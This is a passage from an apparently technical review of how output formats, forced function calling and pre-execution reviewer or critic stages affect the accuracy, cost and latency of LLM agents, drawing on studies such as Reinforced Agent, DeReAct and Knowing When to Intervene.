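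The model completed both phases in one response, so it needed only an instruction about the order. The delayed version also had an easier format, with three main fields instead of seven. Some of the recovery may come from this smaller schema, because both models did well with a light one.

Fan also tested a version with separate calls for reasoning and for submitting the answer through a tool. Haiku scored 86% and GPT-4o-mini 59%, compared with 84% and 55% for delayed formatting in one response. On 100 problems, differences of 2 and 4 points could easily be due to chance, so they give little reason to use a second call.

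### Why forced function calling did so badly

Many providers let developers require a response to contain a tool call, a setting known as forced function calling. With this setting, GPT-4o-mini solved 10% of Fan's problems, compared with 60% in free text. The response consisted only of the call's arguments, so the model had to start filling in fields before it had worked out the answer, and it wrote a median of 328 tokens instead of 752.

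When the tool was optional, GPT-4o-mini used it for only 8 of the 100 problems and got 57% right overall. The larger GPT-4o often wrote its reasoning and a tool call in the same response, and also got 57%, about the same as in free text. Tool calls therefore don't seem to lower accuracy as long as the model can reason first.

A developer may well force the action stage of a two-stage agent to call a tool, which on Claude models also rules out built-in thinking before the call. Forcing the call is reasonable if the review ends with a clear decision, such as "refuse the refund", but riskier if the review only lists facts, like the table in the file-lock experiment.

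*When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026), a study of business decisions, suggests that whether the model reasons matters more than the output format. In 89 of the study's cases, the correct action was to call a tool. Without reasoning, the model chose the call in 50.6% of these cases when it wrote JSON and in 62.9% when it answered with a single token. With reasoning, it chose the call in more than 93% of them in either format.

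### Are the strongest models immune?

Lee and colleagues found almost no format tax in the newest commercial models they tested. Fan objects that a model may seem immune only because the tasks are too easy for it. On 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON, a drop of 5.3 points before rounding.

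The drop amounts to seven problems, since Opus solved ten only in free text and three only in JSON. That split could be due to chance ($p = 0.092$). On 198 science questions, Opus scored 4.0 points lower in JSON, which is also not significant. Combining the two tests gives $p = 0.024$, but Fan decided to combine them after seeing the results. Adding a third benchmark, where the formats made no difference, raises $p$ to 0.17. With extended thinking, the AIME gap shrank to 2.3 points.

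In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found no causal effect of the output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They tested GPT-4o on eight tasks with JSON, XML and YAML, and varied the wording of the instructions separately from the format.

The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two significance thresholds. Format had a significant effect at one or both thresholds in three combinations, and the effect wasn't always harmful. JSON lowered accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, while YAML raised accuracy on the last-letters task from 94.0% to 97.7%. The tests could also miss moderate effects. On one set of questions about computer operations, JSON scored 33% and free text 25%, but the difference was not significant. Such a null result can't rule out a 5-point loss like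 the one Fan reports.

Yuan and colleagues used a simple format with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. More elaborate formats can also work if they leave room for reasoning. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a logic system whose JSON has a free-text reasoning field at the start of every goal, derivation and verdict. With models such as Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, its accuracy was within 0.1 points of plain chain of thought on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

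A strong model is expected to lose almost no performance when it has to follow a modest schema, though it may still lose a few points on problems near the limit of its ability. Models that always think before they write will reason first whatever format the developer requests.

### From exam questions to tool calls

Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling. Their formats only determine how an answer looks, whereas the fields of a tool call are part of the action, and leaving one out can make the action wrong. Each of their tests also consists of one question and one answer, while an agent makes many smaller decisions, often with less to work out at each step, and gets feedback when a call fails.

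Experiments on tool choice are closer to what an agent does. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) moves the choice into a separate step in which the model lists every tool with a "YES" or "NO". Accuracy rose from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5%. Somma, Plante and Premji (2026) repeated the test with 14 models in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* and got 47.4% for structured calls and 62.3% for plain text.

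The effect of format varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 61.9% in plain text and 18.8% with structured calls, GPT-5 did about equally well with both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better with structured calls (82.1% against 48.3%). Two models almost always returned errors when making structured calls, and Somma and colleagues counted their accuracy as zero. Without those two models, plain text scored about 8.5 points higher on average.

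The plain-text prompt also included a line for thinking and required a decision on every tool, so the format was not the only difference. The models chose tools for a single message without filling in any arguments. A shop's agent also has to supply the right order number and amount, which these experiments don't test.

### Turning a correct decision into a valid action

An agent can know what to do and still fail to express it in a form the software accepts. *HaReCAP* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen that accepts only exact commands. It starts from ReCAP, an agent that breaks a goal into ever smaller subtasks. When ReCAP reaches the subtask "pick up onion1 from board1", it still needs a model call to produce the valid command "Pick up onion1 from board1 using robot1".

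Such calls made up 24% to 46% of all model calls in ReCAP's successful runs, depending on the environment. Liu and colleagues replaced many of them with rules learned from those runs. Each rule pairs a type of subtask with a type of command and omits the numbers of particular objects. The software applies a rule only if exactly one of the currently valid commands fits it and includes every object in the subtask. If several commands fit, the software calls the model.

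The rules hardly affected success. In the simpler kitchen tasks, the agent succeeded in 74% to 76% of cases with the rules, depending on how much past evidence a rule needed, and in 75% without them. In ALFWorld, it solved one fewer game out of 134 with the rules. On tasks the agent solved both with and without the rules, they reduced token use by 15% to 20% at the default setting.

These results may overstate performance on new tasks, because the kitchen rules probably came from the same tasks that Liu and colleagues used for the test. The rules came from 121 successful runs, and ReCAP's success rates of 75% and 46% would produce exactly 121 successes if each of the two sets had 100 tasks.

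The experiment suggests that ordinary software could do part of the action stage's work in a two-stage agent. If a review ends with "refund the kettle in full" and the customer has ordered only one kettle, the software can find the order number and write the tool call. If the customer has ordered two, the software should pass the decision back to the model. Such rules can't correct a wrong recommendation, though.

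## How many errors does a reviewer fix, and how many does it add?

A pre-execution reviewer fixes some wrong actions and makes some right ones wrong, so it helps only if the agent is wrong often enough. At the best rates of fixing and adding errors in one well-known study, the agent has to fail more than about 24% of the time for the reviewer to help, although those rates are inconsistent with the accuracy figures in the same paper. Measured effects range from a gain of 23 percentage points on one set of tasks to a loss of about 26 on another. Some of the gains come from using a stronger model as the reviewer rather than from adding a second stage.

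### The break-even rule

Let $e$ be the share of tasks that an agent gets wrong without review. Let $h$ be the share of those failures that review turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. Review gains $eh$ and loses $(1-e)d$, so it helps when

$$eh > (1-e)d$$

Collecting the terms in $e$ gives $e(h+d) > d$, and therefore

$$e > \frac{d}{h+d}$$

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule in this form. With $h = 36.8\%$ and $d = 11.7\%$, the threshold $d/(h+d)$ is $0.117/0.485$, or about 24%.

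Suppose the online shop's agent makes 1,000 refund decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer with these rates fixes 37 of the 100 but spoils 105 of the other 900, which leaves 168 wrong decisions. If the agent had got 400 wrong, the same reviewer would fix 147 and spoil 70, leaving 323. In both cases the reviewer is about three times as likely to fix a wrong decision as to spoil a right one, but when the agent is more accurate, there are many more right decisions for the reviewer to spoil.

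The requirement is stricter for agents that succeed more often. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that $h$ must be more than three times $d$ if the agent already succeeds 75% of the time, and more than 19 times $d$ if it succeeds 95% of the time. At 95%, a reviewer that spoils more than 5.3% of right actions can't raise the agent's success rate, even if the reviewer fixes every error. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in models that revise their own answers, and presents it as most relevant to reasoning models, which are right most of the time.

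The rule counts all errors as equally bad, but the shop may care more about some than others. For example, the agent's typical error might be to pay a refund it shouldn't, and the reviewer's might be to refuse one that is due. If fixing an error matters $w$ times as much as spoiling a success, the threshold becomes $d/(wh+d)$. With $w = 5$ and the rates above, it falls from 24% to 6%.

It is also risky to apply one system's $h$ and $d$ to another. Reitich gave two small models the same 500 arithmetic problems, then showed each model the other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 fixed 32 of its 81 errors after reading Mistral's solutions but spoiled 114 of its 419 right answers. Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 errors after reading Llama's solutions and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right answers. A better agent may also have a lower $h$, because its remaining errors are likely to be the hard ones.

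Success rates before and after review give only the difbetween the number of errors a reviewer fixes and the number it adds. Reitich reanalyses an older test in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and went from 191 right to 183. It could have changed eight right answers to wrong ones and fixed none, or changed 17 and fixed all nine of its original errors. To find out which happened, a developer has to record the outcome of each task both with and without review.

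### How Reinforced Agent works

*Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026), a study from Apple, tested reviewers that check tool calls before they run. In the main version, if the reviewer finds an error in a proposed call, the software adds the criticism to the agent's prompt and the agent tries again. The loop ends when the reviewer approves a call or after a set number of reviews, usually two or five.

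In one example, a user asks for the weather in New York City. The agent proposes a call with the location "NYC" and the temperature in Celsius. The reviewer objects that the temperature for a US city should be in Fahrenheit, the agent changes the call, and the reviewer approves it.

Ta and colleagues also tried two selection variants, in which the agent writes five candidate responses at different temperatures. In one, the reviewer picks the best response. In the other, it scores each from 0 to 1, and the software uses the highest-scoring one. Neither reviewer can explain a mistake to the agent or correct a decision when all five candidates are wrong.

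### One domain accounts for the gain

$\tau^2$-Bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The agent talks to simulated customers, calls tools and has to follow each company's policy. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o as both agent and reviewer, averaged over three runs. The "general" prompt has the reviewer check whether the response is correct in context, while the "specific" prompt has it focus on policies and preconditions.

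| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 42.0 | 62.9 | 41.2 | 48.7 |
| Feedback, general prompt | 40.7 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Feedback, specific prompt | 40.7 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 52.9 |
| Pick one of five, general prompt | 42.7 | 61.1 | 38.0 | 47.3 |
| Pick one of five, specific prompt | 48.0 | 61.4 | 48.2 | 52.5 |
| Score five, general prompt | 47.3 | 60.5 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
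| Score five, specific prompt | 46.7 | 65.8 | 48.8 | 53.8 |

The overall gain of 7.1 points, from 48.7% to 55.8%, comes entirely from telecom, where success rose by 22.8 points, while success fell slightly in the other two domains. Without review, the agent failed about as often in airline as in telecom, so the break-even rule with one fixed pair of rates can't explain why review helped in telecom but not in airline. Scoring five candidates with the specific prompt gave a smaller average gain but was the only version to improve all three domains. A company whose work resembles the airline tasks might prefer it, though the differences on those tasks are small enough that they could be noise.

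The reviewer reduced the number of failures and also changed which kinds occurred. Ta and colleagues report each kind as a share of all failures, so the two columns of shares are hard to compare when the totals differ. The last two columns below convert the shares into percentages of all tasks, assuming that the shares describe the best feedback version and that the average failure rates of 51.3% and 44.2% apply.

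| Kind of failure | Share of failures, no reviewer | Share of failures, with reviewer | Share of tasks, no reviewer | Share of tasks, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violation | 31% | 18% | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| Missing context | 24% | 15% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Wrong tool | 19% | 22% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Wrong arguments | 16% | 18% | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| Over-verbalisation | 10% | 27% | 5.1% | 11.9% |

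Policy violations fell by 13 points as a share of failures and roughly halved as a share of tasks. In one example, the airline's policy requires the agent to check that seats are available before booking a flight. The agent tries to book without checking, and the reviewer points this out. Wrong tools and arguments hardly changed as a share of tasks, although they look more common in the first two columns. The reviewer was therefore good at noticing skipped rules but did not help with badly chosen or badly written calls.

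Over-verbalisation, in which the agent talks too much, rose by 17 points as a share of failures. Ta and colleagues attribute this to a reviewer that objects when a response contains only a tool call. The reviewer had the same fault on BFCL, the tool-call benchmark, where it rejected valid calls as incomplete because they contained no results, although the calls hadn't run yet. These rejections caused needless rounds of review in 23% of cases, and an explicit instruction reduced that to 8%.

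### Small gains on single tool calls

On BFCL's curated requests, GPT-4o alone was right on 90.9% of those that some tool could handle and 84.9% of those that no tool could. Adding GPT-4o as a reviewer with the general prompt raised the scores to 91.4% and 89.6%. The best version scored 92.5% and 90.4%, using GPT-5 mini as the reviewer and a prompt that another model had repeatedly rewritten based on the reviewer's mistakes.

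On BFCL's harder requests, which come from users, this version raised accuracy from 77.6% to 83.6% when no tool fit the request but lowered it from 79.2% to 78.5% when one did. The reviewer mainly helped by stopping calls that the agent shouldn't make, an error that reasoning often made worse in the tests of tool hallucination.

The only base agent tested was the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. A newer agent makes fewer errors, so a reviewer has less to fix and more correct actions it could wrongly change. These gains may therefore not carry over to newer agents, even if the reviewer improves too.

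### Helpfulness and harmfulness

Ta and colleagues call the two rates in the break-even rule *helpfulness* and *harmfulness*. They measured them on BFCL's curated requests:

| Reviewer | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general prompt | 30.2% | 14.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 34.9% | 12.9% | 27% |
| o3-mini, improved prompt | 36.8% | 11.7% | 24% |

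The abstract defines helpfulness as the percentage of the agent's errors that feedback corrects, and harmfulness as the percentage of correct responses that feedback degrades. The thresholds in the last column follow from these definitions. By them, all three reviewers should have made GPT-4o worse on BFCL, since GPT-4o was wrong on only 9% to 15% of requests.

Yet the o3-mini reviewer reportedly raised accuracy to 91.8% on requests that a tool could handle, which is impossible under the abstract's definition. If the reviewer makes 11.7% of correct answers wrong, even a perfect agent would drop to 88.3%, and an imperfect one would score lower because the reviewer fixes only 36.8% of its errors.

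The methods section instead defines both rates as percentages of all test cases, but the figures don't fit that definition either. Review would then have added $36.8 - 11.7 = 25.1$ points, so an agent that ended at 91.8% would have started at 66.7%, with errors in 33.3% of cases. The reviewer can't have fixed errors in 36.8% of cases if only 33.3% had errors.

Neither the paper nor its appendix says how many cases the percentages are based on. Ta and colleagues took the rates from a separate experiment, whose accuracy figures differ from those in the main results. With the improved prompt and GPT-4o as reviewer, accuracy on requests that no tool could handle is 90.4% in one place and 84.6% in another.

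The percentages may refer only to cases in which the reviewer objected. A hundred objections would then fix about 37 responses, spoil about 12 and leave the correctness of the rest unchanged. This would fit the small overall gains, but it would make the 24% threshold meaningless, because review would help at any error rate as long as objections fixed more responses than they spoiled. The 24% is best treated as an illustration of the rule.

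### Two studies whose rates add up

The same count of errors fixed and added can be applied to a navigation study. *Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that follows recorded city routes. A trained navigation model proposes each movement, and a vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) keeps or revises it before the agent executes it.

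Review turned 32.72% of failed routes into successes and 2.19% of successful routes into failures. The navigation model alone failed on 22.16% of routes, far above the break-even rate of about 6%. The expected change is

$$0.2216 \times 0.3272 - 0.7784 \times 0.0219 \approx 0.055$$

which matches the reported rise from 77.84% to 83.38%.

Little of this gain came from review alone. When the reviewer only took a second look at the current observations, success rose by 0.47 points, to 78.31%. It reached 82.37% when the reviewer also had a record of earlier steps and a current subgoal that the system kept updated, and 83.38% when a video model showed the reviewer what the proposed movement might reveal. This is what one would expect if the value of review depends mainly on what the reviewer can see.

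Vasudev and colleagues found the opposite balance. They trained a small critic model to predict whether an agent's run was heading for failure. Given one failing and one successful example, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The critic stepped in after an action rather than before it, but this involves the same trade-off between fixing errors and adding them.

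On HotPotQA questions, the best form of intervention lowered the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64.0% to 38.5%. It lowered Qwen-3-8B's by 2.3 points and did not change GLM-4.7's. Timing the interventions with the critic was little better than timing them at random. Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 57.0% of questions without intervention, 51.0% with the critic at its usual setting, and 49.0% with random interventions at the same frequency. Nearly all of the harm came from interventions in the first two steps that made the agent change course when it had been about to succeed.

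Even a critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would have added 4.0 to 7.7 points. A correction helps only if the agent can make good use of it, and these agents often couldn't.

Intervention helped in ALFWorld, where Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time in a pilot. It rescued about 12% of failures and disrupted about 56% of successes. At those rates, intervention helps only when the agent fails more than about 82% of the time. Vasudev and colleagues propose running a 50-task pilot like this one as a test before deployment. The percentages are consistent with three runs of the pilot that had 16 successes in total, nine of which the critic disrupted. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%. A developer whose agent has a failure rate near the threshold would need a larger pilot.

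### Why random review identifies a causal effect

Averages over whole tasks don't show which actions are worth reviewing. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed actions in ordinary use would be misleading too. If the shop reviewed only large refunds, the reviewed actions might go wrong more often because large refunds are harder.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, avoid this problem by choosing at random which tool calls to review. Each time the agent proposes a call, the software freezes the proposal, then sends it to a reviewer with probability one half and otherwise runs it directly. The software makes a new random choice for each call.

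Since the proposal is fixed before the random choice, nothing about the task, the conversation or the agent can influence which calls get a review. For any type of call, reviewed and unreviewed cases therefore differ only by chance and by the review itself. If $x$ is everything recorded before the choice and $Y$ is the result of the whole task, the effect of review is

$$b(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, \text{review}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, \text{no review}]$$

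The effect $b(x)$ includes everything that follows from the review, such as a different reply from the customer or a different next call. Averaging $b(x)$ over all proposals to cancel an order gives the effect of reviewing a cancellation. Later calls in both groups still have an even chance of review, so the average isn't the effect of reviewing one call in an otherwise unreviewed task.

To reduce noise, Sawarni and colleagues also train a model to predict the result with review, $\hat m_1$, and without it, $\hat m_0$. With $A = 1$ for a reviewed call and $A = 0$ for an unreviewed one, each call gets the score

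$$\hat m_1 - \hat m_0 + 2A(Y - \hat m_1) - 2(1-A)(Y - \hat m_0)$$

and the average score estimates the effect. The factor of 2 makes up for seeing each outcome only half the time.

Suppose the true chances of success are 0.7 with review and 0.5 without, but the model predicts 0.6 and 0.5. The predictions alone give an effect of 0.1. On average, the correction for reviewed calls adds $2 \times \tfrac12 \times (0.7 - 0.6) = 0.1$ and the correction for unreviewed calls adds nothing, so the average estimate is 0.2, the true effect. Because the probability of review is known, poor predictions make the estimate noisier without biasing it.

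### Which tool calls benefit from review

The experiments used two agents, one based on GPT-5 nano and the other on Claude Haiku 5.5. Each completed 2,280 customer-service runs in $\tau$-bench Retail and 3,096 runs in ToolSandbox, where an agent operates a simulated phone. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, could approve the agent's proposal, replace it with a single tool call, or ask the user a question. In ToolSandbox, it could also replace the proposal with another reply. It had no access to the shop's database or the phone's hidden state.

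Retail scores each run on whether the task succeeds, while ToolSandbox gives partial credit for how closely a run meets the task's requirements. Sawarni and colleagues show most of the effects in charts and give numbers for only a few.

| Benchmark and agent | Type of proposed call | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 nano | All reads, and all writes | Positive |
| | Identifying the customer, reading order details | Positive |
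| | Reading the product catalogue | Unclear |
| | Cancelling an order, changing its items | Positive |
| | Changing the payment method | Unclear |
| Retail, Claude Haiku 5.5 | All reads | Close to zero |
| | Reading account details | Positive |
| ToolSandbox, GPT-5 nano | Time and calculations, as a group | +1.8 points (−0.2 to 3.8) |
| | Building a timestamp | +6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6) |
| | Converting seconds to hours and minutes | Unclear, with a very wide interval |

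"Reads" look up information and "writes" change it. "Unclear" means that the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the time and calculation group also includes zero.

Review helped with some reads, even though reads change nothing in the database. An agent that looks up the wrong customer may go on to cancel the wrong order, so checking the lookup can prevent a later error. An average can hide which reads are worth reviewing. For Haiku, review helped with account-detail reads, but its effect over all reads was close to zero. In ToolSandbox, the effects varied between the two agents as well as between types of call, so the calls worth reviewing for one agent may differ from those for another.

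The timestamp result is tentative because ToolSandbox has 49 groups of calls and the intervals are not adjusted for testing so many. Even if review had no effect on any group, we would expect one or two intervals to lie above zero by chance. The timestamp result has an uncorrected $p$-value of about 0.018, which would not be significant after a standard correction for 49 tests. An effect is plausible, since the agent has to combine the parts of a date and time correctly, and that seems like the kind of work where a second look would help. Sawarni and colleagues recommend using such results to choose targets for a separate trial.

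They did run a follow-up of this kind in Retail, testing nine policies for GPT-5 nano that each review one type of call and let every other call run directly. All nine had a higher estimated success rate than no review. They ran each policy 456 times and predicted its gain from the original randomised runs. The measured gain fell within the predicted interval for eight of the nine, so the randomised data seem to be a fair guide to simple review policies, at least on this benchmark.

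### Is it the second stage or the better reviewer?

The random choice makes it possible to estimate the effect of review by GPT-6 Luna, a different model from either agent. Luna ran at high reasoning effort, while GPT-5 nano ran at minimal effort and Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort. Luna could also replace an agent's call with its own, so in some steps a stronger model did the agent's work. In one Retail run, for example, Luna replaced an invalid exchange request and the task succeeded.

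In ToolSandbox, the reviewer also received rules for the tools and automatic checks of the arguments. The agent saw only the conversation and the tool descriptions, which were deliberately scrambled in some versions of the tasks. The 6.9 points for timestamps may therefore reflect a better model, more reasoning or better documentation, as well as a separate check.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) comes closer to separating these factors, though it uses mathematics problems instead of actions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered each of 100 olympiad problems once, and three reviewers judged the same answers. When a reviewer rejected an answer, Gemini revised it once in response to the criticism.

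| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Fixed | Spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The same-model reviewer caught the most errors but also rejected about a third of the right answers. Its 6-point gain could be due to chance. The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant, although the difference between the two reviewers is not. Llama-3.1-8B could solve almost none of the problems itself and changed nothing.

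Gemini's self-review did little damage mainly because Gemini kept 15 of the 18 correct answers that the review rejected. It changed the other three to wrong answers. At these rates, self-review corrects as many answers as it spoils when about 24% of the original answers are wrong. If all 18 correct answers had become wrong, that threshold would have been about 65%, and accuracy would have fallen to 43%. An agent can't keep a correct tool call in this way if software blocks every call the reviewer rejects.

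Some newer models also review their own choices poorly. *SIRIS* (2026) asks models whether a recommendation still holds when the simulator behind it contains errors, then has them review their choice. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 31 wrong choices and spoiled 10 correct ones, which raised its score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra fixed 17 and spoiled 15, for a gain of 1 point.

The best evidence that a same-model reviewer can help an agent act is the telecom result in *Reinforced Agent*, where GPT-4o checked its own calls. But the reviewer added up to five rounds of computation and more than doubled the running time, and Ta and colleagues didn't give the single agent the same amount of extra reasoning.

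Sawarni and colleagues' method could answer the question if it had more options at each random choice. The software could run the call directly, let the agent reconsider it in the same conversation, send it to a separate call of the same model, or send it to a stronger model. The three reviewing options would need the same information and the same limit on reasoning. Comparing the agent's reconsideration with the same model's review in a separate call would then measure what the separate call adds, and comparing that review with the stronger model's would measure the value of a better reviewer.

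## When is a second pass worth its cost?

A second call raises the price of a decision only slightly if it can reuse the first call's prompt, and by about three quarters if it can't. The gain in accuracy depends mostly on the model. In the most detailed test so far, extra stages raised a weak agent's success rate by about 7 percentage points and left the strongest agent's almost unchanged. Switching to a stronger model usually improved results more than adding stages did, and cost less.

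### The price of one decision

Suppose an agent has an 8,000-token context and writes 600 tokens of reasoning and 60 tokens of action. With one call, it reads 8,000 tokens and writes 660. With two calls, the reviewer stage reads 8,000 tokens and writes 600, then the action stage reads 8,600 and writes 60. The two-stage agent therefore reads 16,600 tokens in total and still writes 660.

Anthropic charges $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million tokens written for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. At these prices, the single call costs $0.0113 and the two calls cost $0.0199, which is 76% more.

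Prompt caching can remove most of this difference. The provider stores its processing of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt starts with the same text. At Anthropic's standard rates, storing a token for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each reuse costs a tenth of the normal input price. A single-pass agent also benefits, because each step repeats the text of earlier steps, so a fair comparison uses caching for both designs.

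The table assumes that each tool result is 340 tokens long, that the rest of the 8,000 tokens comes from earlier steps, and that each call stores everything it reads. It leaves out the stages' own short instructions.

| Design | Cost of 1,000 decisions | Extra cost of the second call |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no cache | $11.30 | |
| Two calls, no cache | $19.90 | 76% |
| One call, with cache | $5.25 | |
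| Two calls that share a cache | $6.11 | 16% |
| Two calls with a cache each | $7.26 | 38% |

Two calls can share a cache only if their prompts begin with exactly the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the cache covers the tools, then the system prompt (the standing instructions), then the messages, and that a change anywhere means recomputing everything after it. A reviewer stage with its own system prompt, or without the action stage's tools, therefore can't use the action stage's cache. To share a cache, both stages need the same tools and system prompt, with their separate instructions at the end of the conversation. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* arranges its roles this way. Stages that run on different models can never share a cache.

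Caches also expire. Anthropic counts the five minutes from the start of a request, so a review that takes four minutes leaves one minute to start the next call. OpenAI keeps prompts for 30 minutes by default on GPT-5.6 and later models, if the shared part has at least 1,024 tokens. Even then, reuse isn't guaranteed. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a user reports that a prompt reused nothing even though its first 3,900 or so tokens matched an earlier prompt and only the ending was new. Developers can check for reuse in the usage figures that come with each response.

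Published estimates of savings can be too high. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, running one set of roles as a single conversation cut the cost of a HotpotQA test from $1.44 to a simulated $0.53. The simulation charges for the final conversation only once, as if rereading it were free. With real caching on an open model, Qwen-3 8B, the time per programming problem hardly changed, going from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds for one set of roles and from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds for another.

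For the online shop, the price of tokens hardly matters. Without a cache, the second call adds $0.0086 per decision. If the kettle cost $39.90, preventing one wrong refund in about 4,600 decisions would pay for the extra calls, provided they cause no new errors. Delays and new errors are likely to cost the shop far more than tokens.

### How long the user waits

Ta and colleagues measured the delay from their pre-execution reviewer, with GPT-4o as both agent and reviewer.

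| Test | Measure | Without reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, one request | Mean | 1.27 s | 7.87 s |
| | Median | 0.79 s | 4.44 s |
| | Slowest 5% took at least | 3.53 s | 22.1 s |
| $\tau^2$-Bench, whole conversation | Mean | 158.7 s | 384.3 s |
| | Median | 116.2 s | 259.0 s |
| | Slowest 5% took at least | 469.1 s | 988.0 s |

The mean time rose 6.2-fold on single requests and 2.4-fold in conversations. The reviewer added roughly 5.6 seconds per turn in conversations, which have about 40 turns, so the smaller ratio doesn't mean that each review was faster. On BFCL there were 1.33 reviews per request. If a retry takes as long as a first attempt, each review took between four and five seconds, more than three times as long as the original tool call, probably because the reviewer has to write a detailed assessment, while a tool call is only a line or two.

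A reviewer stage that runs before the action should cause less delay, because it writes reasoning that a single-pass agent would write anyway. The main added delay is the wait for the second call to start responding. For older Claude models, Anthropic reports a wait of 1.6 seconds with a 10,000-token prompt, or 1.1 seconds with caching. If the action stage also thinks before it acts, its thinking time adds to the delay.

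### DeReAct

In a ReAct agent, the same model chooses each action, allows it to run and decides when the task is finished. Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeReAct*, argue that this lets errors spread and lets the agent stop on an unsupported answer. They divide the work between three parts:

- **The Brain** reasons and proposes one command at a time, with the same prompt as the ReAct agent in the comparison.
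- **The Critic** is a pre-execution reviewer. It checks the command for syntax errors and, depending on the benchmark, for security problems or breaches of the task's stated requirements. It does not judge strategy. If it rejects a command, nothing runs and the Brain receives an explanation.
- **The Context Manager** reads the result of each executed command and rewrites a summary called the STATE. This is meant to contain only facts that the environment supports, without the Brain's unverified reasoning. The Context Manager also decides whether the task is complete, and can veto the Brain's final answer.

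The Context Manager resembles a reviewer stage because it describes the situation before the Brain chooses the next action, but its prompt forbids it to suggest that action. In the kettle example, it would record that the order arrived 41 days ago and leave the decision to the Brain. It would also keep the task open until the payment system confirmed any refund.

For research questions, the STATE labels each piece of evidence by how directly it answers the question. If the question asks what a file contains, reading the file counts as "confirmed", while seeing its name in a folder counts as "indirect". The STATE is not completely separate from the Brain's reasoning, because the Context Manager's input includes the Brain's stated intent for each command. Keeping unverified claims out of the STATE therefore depends on how well the Context Manager's model does its job.

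The Critic also has a flaw. The software blocks any command that the Critic approves with confidence below 0.7. For programming tasks, however, the Critic's prompt includes an instruction to prefer approval when confidence is that low, so a Critic that follows the prompt can block a command by approving it.

### What each part contributed

Vohra and colleagues tested three models as the Brain: Qwen3-Coder-480B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, from weakest to strongest. GAIA has 165 questions that require research and tools. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real problems in software projects, and 489 of its tasks were usable. Each agent tried every task three times. The table gives ReAct's Pass@1 (the average success rate of a single attempt) and the change in percentage points from adding one or both parts.

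| Benchmark and Brain | ReAct | Both parts | Context Manager only | Critic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Qwen3 | 34.9% | +6.5 | +4.9 | +0.7 |
| GAIA, Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | +4.2 | +4.4 | +1.2 |
| GAIA, Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | +1.0 | +1.0 | −2.2 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3 | 37.0% | +7.0 | −3.5 | +6.6 |
| SWE-bench, Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | +5.2 | +3.3 | +2.4 |
| SWE-bench, Opus 4.5 | 65.9% | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

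Both gains for Qwen3 are statistically significant, as is Sonnet's gain on SWE-bench. Sonnet's gain on GAIA and both changes for Opus could be due to chance.

The Critic rarely rejected commands from the stronger Brains. In the full system, it rejected about 2% of Sonnet's commands and 1% to 2% of Opus's, compared with 28% of Qwen3's on GAIA and 16% on SWE-bench. Opus still failed more than a third of the tasks, so the lack of improvement wasn't due to having too few failures to fix. Presumably, a syntax check and a summary don't catch its remaining errors.

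Frequent intervention did not always improve results. On both GAIA and SWE-bench, the Context Manager vetoed about 93% of the final answers Qwen3 submitted. Used alone, it raised Qwen3's success rate on GAIA but lowered it on SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4.7 read a sample of these SWE-bench runs and rated the STATE summaries as good in only 28% of them.

On SWE-bench, the full system raised Qwen3's single-attempt success rate by 7.0 points, but the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts rose by 4.5 points. Part of the gain therefore came from solving tasks more consistently that Qwen3 could already solve sometimes.

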